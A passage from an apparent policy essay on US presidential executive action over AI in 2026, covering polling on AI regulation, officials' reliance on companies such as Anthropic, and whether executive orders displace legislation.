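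Presidents seem to respond to public opinion. Christenson and Kriner (2019), in *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?*, tested whether changes in a president's approval rating help to predict how many major executive orders follow. Presidents issued more when their ratings rose and fewer when their ratings were low. That supports Posner and Vermeule's view that public opinion constrains presidents. But it also gives a popular president a freer hand, so it offers little protection to a company or minority that most people dislike.

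Trump doesn't fit the pattern well. Dey notes in *Presidents and Popularity* that Trump issued close to 100 executive orders in his first two years despite historically low ratings, though not all were significant.

The public may also need help restraining presidents from the institutions that Posner and Vermeule consider weak. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) reports five survey experiments in which support for unilateral action fell when members of Congress objected to it on either constitutional or policy grounds. *Checking the American Presidency*, a Law & Liberty review of Reeves and Rogowski's later book, goes further, arguing that formal checks and balances are what really restrain presidents.

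Members of Congress can object only to actions they know about. On June 18, two days after Bloomberg published the leaked June letter, four House members questioned its legal basis. Without the leak, they would have had much less to challenge.

### What Americans want from AI regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI but don't trust the government to do it well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Republicans, 53% thought it had done too little. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate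 AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

People don't seem to value speed for its own sake either. In an earlier Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, and 9% put fast development first.

The most relevant poll is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, while the order against Anthropic was in force. It found that 80% thought the federal government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system. 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, while 16% thought the company should. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government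 and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% didn't know enough to say.

Supporters of the June order can fairly cite the 80%. But in the same poll, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems and 89% wanted companies to publish safety-test results, and the letter involved neither. The questions also refer to "the government" without separating Congress from the president, so people who support a power to block models may not support a president who claims that power alone.

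Voters seem to prefer binding measures to voluntary ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative the pollsters offered. Because respondents had to choose between fixed options, the results may make their views look firmer than they are.

If presidents were as sensitive to opinion as Vermeule suggests, such numbers should have produced binding rules. Trump instead signed an order on voluntary review, which CSIS thought put his administration at odds with most of the country. But he did respond to public concern in September. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting on the accord, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Public opinion may make a president do something visible without determining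 whether it binds anyone, perhaps because voters can see a signing much more easily than they can judge an audit.

### Dependence on a few companies

Governing by executive action is riskier for democracy when officials rely on the companies they oversee. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and agencies rushed to get access to the model. CSIS concluded that AI developers, not the federal government, were determining how fast the technology advanced and shaping policy debates at the highest levels.

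Officials who depend on a company's account can be misled in either direction, because a developer may play down a danger to avoid an order or exaggerate it to make its product look powerful. An industry figure with access to Anthropic's early testing programme told the Washington Examiner, in *Security expert*, that some public statements about Mythos "were exaggerated". Rivals and investors, such as Amazon in the June case, also have their own interests.

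Congress depends on the same companies, so legislation doesn't remove the problem. But a committee can question rival companies and independent researchers in public, where other people can point out mistakes. Nobody else hears what a company says in a private call with the White House. Just Security argues that large companies that are confident of their access may gain more from shaping this kind of discretion than from comprehensive regulation.

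The best counterexample is the government's AI testing centre, which the executive branch created without a new statute. Officials with their own test results depend less on what companies tell them, but the public benefits less now that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

### Whether orders displace legislation

An executive order could also make a statute less likely. If the president signs an order after an incident frightens the public, people may assume that the government has dealt with the problem, and legislators may lose their reason to hurry. That would leave a weaker or less durable rule than Congress might otherwise have passed.

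Some evidence fits this account. The September accord leaves legislation for later, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who helps decide which bills reach a vote, attended the White House meeting. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled by the end of September, but the accord came so late in the month that it may not have contributed.

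Some evidence suggests that executive action does not displace legislation. In the eight weeks after Trump signed Order 14409, House members released a draft law on AI and introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline seven weeks after the accord. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, but Congress passed very little AI regulation before the orders too. The Kill Switch Act followed a hacking incident, which suggests that new dangers can revive interest in legislation even after a president has acted.

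The effect probably depends on the instrument. A voluntary accord gives companies a reason to tell Congress that a law is unnecessary. A harsh and unpredictable order may instead lead them to favour legislation, because a company that fears another such order has more to gain from a statute with clear limits. Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process after the government shut off its models, but it also signed the accord, so its behaviour is weak evidence for either effect.

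The Remote Access Security Act offers a cleaner test of the displacement claim. The House passed it in January 2026, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule that covers some of the same ground. If the bill now expires in the Senate, that would be weak evidence that the rule displaced it, because the Senate had already gone ten months without acting on the bill before the rule existed. The evidence would be stronger if, in the next Congress, senators who had backed the bill dropped it and gave the rule as their reason.
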